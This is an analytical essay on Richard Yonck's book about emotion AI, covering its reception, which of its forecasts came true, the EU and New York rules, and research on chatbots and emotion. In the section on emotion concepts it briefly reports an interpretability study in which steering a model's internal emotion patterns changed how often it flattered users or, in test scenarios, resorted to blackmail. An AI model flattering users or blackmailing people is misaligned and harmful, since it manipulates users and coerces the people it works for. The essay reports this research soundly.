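Yonck also saw dangers. The publisher's summary lists advanced surveillance and "mass control" among them, along with the popular fear that machines with feelings might break free of human control. A press notice reproduced by the Mohrbooks Literary Agency describes one of the book's examples. A shop analyses a customer's posture and expression to assess her mood, looks through her past purchases, and projects images of her wearing clothes she is already inclined to like.

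In the SAP interview, Yonck applied the idea to buying a car. A salesperson's software could read the buyer's smallest reactions faster and more accurately than any human, and immediately change its script and strategy. As a result, he said, "we're probably not going to get as good a deal".

These warnings follow from the claim that emotion shapes decisions before deliberate thought begins. Someone who can influence a person's feelings can therefore influence choices the person believes are free. Besides privacy, autonomy and free will, Yonck's American Mensa article lists personal and financial security among the things at risk. He stresses that the threats would be automated and programmable.

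The warning about manipulation is stronger than many of the forecasts because it does not depend on very accurate machines. A shop can profit from crude guesses about mood without knowing what any one customer feels. If the guesses raise sales by 2 per cent across a million customers, the shop has a reason to keep using them even though they are often wrong.

In the post on Affectiva's blog, Yonck treated public concern about privacy and security as a stumbling block for the industry that could lead to "regulation overreach". He doubted that regulation would stop the technology completely, because someone somewhere would develop it. He also expected attitudes to privacy to be very different in a few decades, which would make some uses more acceptable. This is compatible with his position in American Mensa, though there he discussed mostly the risk to readers themselves rather than to the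 market. He did urge the industry to set standards early and carefully. He pointed out that the internet's designers had made assumptions about trust that failed as the network grew and became commercial, and that some of its vulnerabilities date from then.

In the same post, Yonck warned that emotion AI was unlikely to avoid an "AI winter" entirely, meaning a period in which disappointment with artificial intelligence causes funding to dry up. He expected that excitement would get ahead of results, companies and governments would cut their investment, and research would continue on a smaller scale until interest returned. He believed that preparing for a winter might soften it, though probably not prevent it. This was a candid warning to publish on the blog of a company that depended on investors. However, the forecast is hard to refute because he gave no date for either the fall or the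 recovery.

### What the reviewers made of it

GeekWire reported in 2017 that the book was a best-seller in two Amazon categories. Kurzweil's review in The New York Times, the most prominent, was warm throughout and praised a "compelling and thorough history" of how technology and emotion have interacted. Library Journal called the book an engaging read for a general audience. The neurologist Richard Cytowic, reviewing it for the New York Journal of Books, disliked nearly everything about it. Joshua New, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, summarised Yonck's view that artificial emotional intelligence will be one of the field's most significant milestones, but did not assess it.

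Cytowic mainly objected that Yonck repeatedly presents decades-old research as new. He quoted the first page, which calls affective computing "a relatively new branch of artificial intelligence", and noted that Picard's book came out in 1997. He added that computers could already recognise and respond to emotions, and that imitating emotions in speech was well advanced. He also found it odd that Yonck referred to Damasio's 1994 work and to the "long-deceased" Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people treat computers as social partners.

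Cytowic's criticism is unfair if it accuses Yonck of disguising the field's age. Yonck's American Mensa article also calls affective computing "relatively new", but in the same sentence dates it to the mid-1990s and credits Picard. At about twenty years old, the field was young compared with artificial intelligence as a whole, which began in the 1950s. Nass died in 2013, less than four years before the book came out, and his death did not make his findings obsolete. Cytowic's criticism is more justified when applied to the publisher's marketing. The blurb calls computers' ability to recognize emotion part of "the next giant step", although Affectiva had already been selling that technology for years.

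Library Journal's reviewer thought the same material, the analysis of past and present developments, was the book's main strength and preferred it to the forecasts. The reviewer singled out robotic animals that comfort people with dementia and systems that help doctors learn what triggers stress. The two reviewers also disagreed about the writing. Cytowic complained of tangents and thought Yonck did not know who his readers were, while Library Journal's reviewer found that the book dealt with one topic at a time and made each accessible with an anecdote or scenario.

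Cytowic was less convincing on the science. He called Yonck's remark that people still find it a challenge to define emotions or account for them "factually incorrect, if not absurd." Yonck was right, since psychologists disagree sharply about what emotions are and how to detect them. Cytowic also mocked Yonck's enthusiasm for practical knowledge without language, which is the basis of the claim about stone tools that Kurzweil found strong.

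Cytowic compared Yonck's future to the space-age cartoon *The Jetsons* and asked why anyone listens to futurists "given their poor track record". He did not identify any forecast that he expected to fail. In the GeekWire profile, Yonck defended forecasting by saying that some events, such as the tides, are very predictable and others less so. That answers the complaint only if the futurist gives the probabilities, and Yonck gave none for the forecasts in the table.

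Kurzweil was the only reviewer who endorsed the book's long-range conclusions, and he already shared them. In his review, he calls the merging of humans with technology "a position I agree with" and says Yonck argues for it "same as I have". The publisher's description of Kurzweil's earlier book *How to Create a Mind* also refers to humans merging with intelligent technology. His praise shows that the idea had a prominent supporter, but it is not an independent judgement.

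Praise on booksellers' pages deserves more caution. Abbey's, an Australian bookshop, prints endorsements and an extract from Kurzweil's review together under the heading "Reviews". Two of the endorsers, el Kaliouby and an executive of Beyond Verbal, a company that analysed emotion in voices, had a business interest in the book's success. Besides the blog post, Yonck's links with Affectiva included a webcast he presented on trends and opportunities in the emotion economy. Smart Eye, which later bought Affectiva, still offers the webcast through *The Future of Emotion AI*.

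Academic journals do not appear to have reviewed the book, nor do the trade magazines Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly. None of the four reviewers asked whether a person's facial expression is good evidence of what they feel.

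## How the forecasts have fared, 2017 to 2026

Only one of the forecasts above, the market figure for 2020, had both a number and a firm date that has now passed, and it was too high. Most of the others have no date or extend well into the 2030s. The assessments in this section are as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Affective computing market reaches $42.5 billion | End of 2020 | Missed |
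| Digital assistants show more emotional awareness | Between 2019 and 2024 | Borne out, though the wording was loose |
| Office and accounting software follows | No date | Too vague to score |
| An "emotion AI winter" | No date | Too vague to score |
| "Regulation overreach" | No date | Too vague to score |
| Emotion AI far beyond the systems of 2017 | 2027 to 2037 | Not yet due, but already true for text |
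| Computers read body language through clothing | When fabrics hold enough sensors | Not yet due |
| Rapid growth in elder care, education and the military | The next few decades | Not yet due; European law now restricts it in schools |
| Marriage to a robot | A few decades, in a fictional scene | Not yet due |
| Conscious machines; merging with AI | No date | Too vague to score |

### Social robots and job interviews

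Home robots were the first part of the emotion economy to fail. By 2019 Jibo, the company founded by Kismet's inventor Cynthia Breazeal, had collapsed, and so had the home robot Kuri. Anki then shut down despite having raised more than $180 million. It sold a robot for only $250, so high prices cannot fully explain the failures. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest article by one of Breazeal's former doctoral students, points to the robots' limited conversation. They handled one exchange at a time and could not return to something their owner had said the day before, and owners soon tired of their tricks.

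SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper lasted longer. The company promoted it as the first machine with emotions. Pepper could keep eye contact and make a little small talk, but Fortune (2021) reported that it never caught on. According to SoftBank executives cited by Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021), people often asked whether it could vacuum. Only 27,000 Peppers were made. Pepper's manufacturer, Aldebaran, went into receivership in June 2025, and the Chinese firm Maxvision bought its assets (The Robot Report).

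Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, depended on its maker's servers. Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* explains that the company could not stay in business after a funding round fell through. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes a farewell video in which an owner tells the robot she loves it and Moxie replies that it loves her too. Yonck was right that people would become attached to such machines, but he gave less attention to whether that attachment would bring in enough money to keep the servers running.

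The use of face reading in recruitment also declined at about the same time. HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions and scores the recordings. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission, calling its tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC 2021). According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company dropped facial analysis in March 2020 after finding that it added little once language analysis had improved.

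HireVue's chief data scientist told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and about 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The content of the answers mattered most. These are the vendor's own figures, and they concern success in a job, not emotion. Still, the finding that faces were hardly useful is more credible because it went against HireVue's commercial interests.

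### The market and Affectiva's sale

MarketsandMarkets, whose forecast Yonck had cited, later estimated the 2020 affective computing market at $28.6 billion, about a third less than it had predicted. It put the market for "emotion detection and recognition", which it forecasts separately, at $19.5 billion that year. Both figures are below the original forecast, and they differ because the two markets are defined differently. A broad definition can include cameras, sensors, general speech software and the consultants who install them.

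Affectiva, the best-known company in the field, reported revenue of $5 million for the year to March 2021, or roughly one dollar in every 5,700 of the larger estimate. This suggests that the estimate covered a wide category. According to Smart Eye (2021), 28 per cent of the world's 500 largest companies, or 140 firms, used Affectiva's technology. Even if those firms had supplied all its revenue, they would have paid only about $36,000 each on average. Emotion AI had spread widely by then, but few customers can have been spending much on it.

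Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking systems for cars, agreed to buy Affectiva in May 2021 for $73.5 million. Smart Eye would pay $67.5 million in new shares and about $6 million in cash, according to Korosec's *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*. The price was nearly fifteen times annual revenue, too high for a distressed sale, but small for the pioneer of a market supposedly worth tens of billions.

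Smart Eye bought Affectiva mainly for help with cars. It already had 84 production contracts for driver monitoring, which checks whether a driver is alert, and Affectiva had been extending its software to the whole cabin. Affectiva's advertising business continued. In December 2025 Smart Eye (2025) still listed Affectiva as part of the group, and estimated that possible further orders from 23 carmakers could bring in 5.5 billion Swedish kronor over the products' lifetimes. Yonck had mentioned software that tracks drivers' attention as one of the systems in development. That technology has succeeded, although the tiredness it detects isn't an emotion.

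In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that inferred emotional states from faces, and it gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Microsoft cited privacy concerns, and said that there is no agreement on what "emotions" are and that the link between expression and feeling does not hold across uses, regions and groups of people. The second reason supports Yonck on a small point, because Cytowic had called his remark about the difficulty of defining emotions absurd. The third is close to the conclusion of Barrett's review. Microsoft kept the capability for some accessibility tools, such as its app Seeing AI.

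Yonck's forecast of an "emotion AI winter" can't be scored, because he did not say how large a fall in investment would count as one. Whether one occurred also depends on how broadly the emotion economy is defined. Several robot makers closed and some face-reading products disappeared, but Affectiva found a buyer, and the chatbots that became popular soon afterwards belong to the emotion economy under any broad definition.

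### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or way of typing.

| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks anger in its employees' voices | Yes |
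| A call centre tracks anger in its customers' voices | No |
| A recruiter uses emotion recognition on applicants | Yes |
| Software infers emotion from how a worker types | Yes |
| Software infers emotion from the words of a text | No; the words are not biometric data |
| A system detects a driver's fatigue | No; fatigue is a physical state |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | No; counting smiles infers no emotion |

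The exceptions are narrow. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that general monitoring for stress or burnout does not count as medical, and that "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. It also notes uncertainty about whether the ban covers a product that infers emotion only as a secondary function, such as a program that transcribes meetings and also rates the mood of those present.

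The law's preamble cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, much the same failings that Barrett and colleagues described, and a footnote in the guidelines cites their review. The guidelines also cite a 2007 paper by el Kaliouby, Picard and a colleague on affective computing and autism as evidence that the technology can be beneficial.

So far, it is hard to call the ban the "regulation overreach" Yonck feared. It covers two settings in which people cannot easily refuse, and most commercial uses remain legal, though the AI Act classes them as high-risk. HireVue and Microsoft had withdrawn their products years before the ban took effect. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, but about a year after the ban began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that none had announced any action under the Act's list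 of prohibited practices. Hungary's data protection authority had already used older law more forcefully, ordering Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices.

The ban directly affects one of Yonck's forecasts. He expected emotion AI to spread through education, but schools in Europe can no longer use it to track pupils' moods. Software that helps detect autism might still be allowed as a medical use.

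The Act does much less about the dangers Yonck described. His car buyer, whose smallest reactions feed the salesperson's software, is a customer, so the ban does not apply. The Act separately prohibits manipulative techniques, but only where they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Paying somewhat too much for a car may not count as significant harm.

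### Chatbot laws in the United States

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In September 2026 California passed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Developers must also assess the risks to children each year and submit to independent audits. OpenAI supported the law.

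New York went further on 28 October 2026. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the state's law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" behaviour towards users under 18, and that from 1 January 2027 a companion chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person or has emotions. Flattery and encouraging secrecy are also on the list. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) also lists building emotional dependency and gives a maximum civil penalty of $25,000. Providers must check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which must not require government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

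Europe restricts machines that recognise emotion, while New York restricts machines that imitate emotion or claim to have it. Once New York's law takes effect, a companion chatbot that gave Moxie's farewell to a child there would probably break the law.

Yonck's worry about overreach applies more strongly here. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. A chatbot that tells a discouraged 14-year-old her essay is good might be encouraging her or flattering her. The law has not taken effect, so nobody can yet say how strictly New York will interpret it.

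### From faces to language

These laws concern a technology that Yonck's 2017 forecasts largely missed. He expected machines to get better at emotion through more sensors and better readings of faces, voices and bodies. The largest change came instead from language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage and then to hold conversations.

Yonck was still cautious in December 2021, less than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Futurist Richard Yonck*, an interview with Profoundly Pointless, he described chat systems as statistical models with no awareness. He admitted that he had expected AI to understand context better by then, and he thought it would improve a good deal over the next decade or two.

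Language avoids some of the difficulties of reading emotion from faces. A scowl might mean anger or bright sunlight, but someone who types "my sister has stopped speaking to me and I'm furious" has given both the feeling and the reason for it. She has also chosen to reveal them, unlike someone whose face twitches on camera. The trend towards natural interfaces continued, as Yonck predicted, but mostly through what people say on purpose. People can lie or hold back in writing, so a model that interprets every word correctly may still be wrong about the writer.

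In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests, with questions such as what a person in a described situation probably feels, or how that person could best handle it. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new questions for each test, and 467 people took the old and new versions, which were about equally difficult.

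That is a large margin, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Some of the original questions may have been in their training data, though that is less likely to explain their scores on the new questions. More importantly, the scoring key defines what a character in a test question feels, but there is no such key for a real user, who may be hiding feelings when they write that everything is fine. The result still shows that the models have excellent knowledge of how emotions usually work, which is enough to count Yonck's forecast about assistants as correct.

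### Emotional reliance

Many people now use this ability for company. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Its definition of a companion was fairly broad, so these figures do not measure how many teenagers consider a chatbot a close friend.

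The most informative experiment on the effects came from Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports on 981 people randomly assigned to nine conditions for four weeks. The conditions combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic the participant chose). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

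The expressive voice did not create the most dependence, although a reader of Yonck would have expected it to. Users of both voices at first seemed less lonely and dependent than users of text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations went with more dependence, so a person can apparently come to rely on a chatbot without confiding in it.

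In every condition, heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less time with other people. This finding is the most likely to alarm legislators, but it is also the weakest evidence of cause, because the experimenters assigned the type of conversation while the participants decided how much to talk. Lonely people may have talked more. A four-week study of adults also tells us little about how years of use would affect a child.

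### Emotion concepts inside a model

Yonck's more speculative idea was that intelligent machines might need emotion "or an analog thereof". Anthropic has since reported something that could be called an analogue in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts of particular emotions. Each pattern becomes active when its emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing. Strengthening or weakening the patterns changed the model's behaviour, including its stated preferences and how often it resorted to flattery or, in test scenarios, blackmail.

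The intervention shows that the patterns help cause the behaviour. In that respect they resemble the "weighting function" Picard wanted. As Anthropic points out, they do not show that the model feels anything. A system that learns to predict human writing needs some way of representing fear, since frightened people write and act differently from calm ones. A novelist can represent a character's terror accurately without being afraid. The study also does not show that the model would be less intelligent without these patterns, which Yonck's idea would require.

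### Yonck's later views

Yonck's view of emotion seems to have changed little. After interviewing him in June 2025, the host of the podcast Crazy Wisdom summarised him as saying that emotions help to set priorities and signal what matters, and that AI built with this understanding could be a better collaborator. The host also described people and machines as partners who evolve together, a milder prospect than the merger with superintelligence that Kurzweil found in the book.

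In April 2026 Yonck told Fisher, in *The Mind at the End of the Universe with Richard Yonck*, that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, because they only use statistics to reflect what people have put on the internet and do not learn from experience of the world as a child does. The Anthropic study makes "only" hard to defend. Training on text explains where a model's emotion concepts came from, but calling the model a reflection of that text leaves out how those concepts affect what it does.

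He is more convincing on why the models seem human. He argues that people attribute minds to things very readily, and that they evolved to do so because mistaking a stick for a snake is much less dangerous than mistaking a snake for a stick. They name their boats and cars. In the 1960s, students and staff at MIT talked to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a very simple program, as if it were a person. In 2021 Yonck had made a similar point about animated faces for chatbots, borrowing the phrase "Darwinian buttons" from the MIT researcher Sherry Turkle. A user's strong impression that a chatbot cares is therefore poor evidence that it does, since a program as simple as ELIZA produced the same impression sixty years ago.

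Yonck doubts that anyone could prove a machine is conscious. He told Fisher that nobody has direct access to another person's experience either, and that people assume others are conscious partly because they belong to the same species, which is reasoning that doesn't apply to machines. He sees a moral dilemma in this and asked "are we creating our overlords or are we creating slaves?", with almost no middle ground between the two.

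Whether language models are conscious is uncertain, but proof is an unusually high standard. Nobody has proved that a dog is conscious, yet most people think it wrong to kick one, because its nerves and behaviour are similar enough to ours to make suffering likely enough. A language model's behaviour is weaker evidence than a dog's, because a model trained on human writing would describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any, while a dog does not learn to whimper from descriptions of pain. Better evidence would have to come from how such systems work inside, and researchers do not yet agree on what to look for there.
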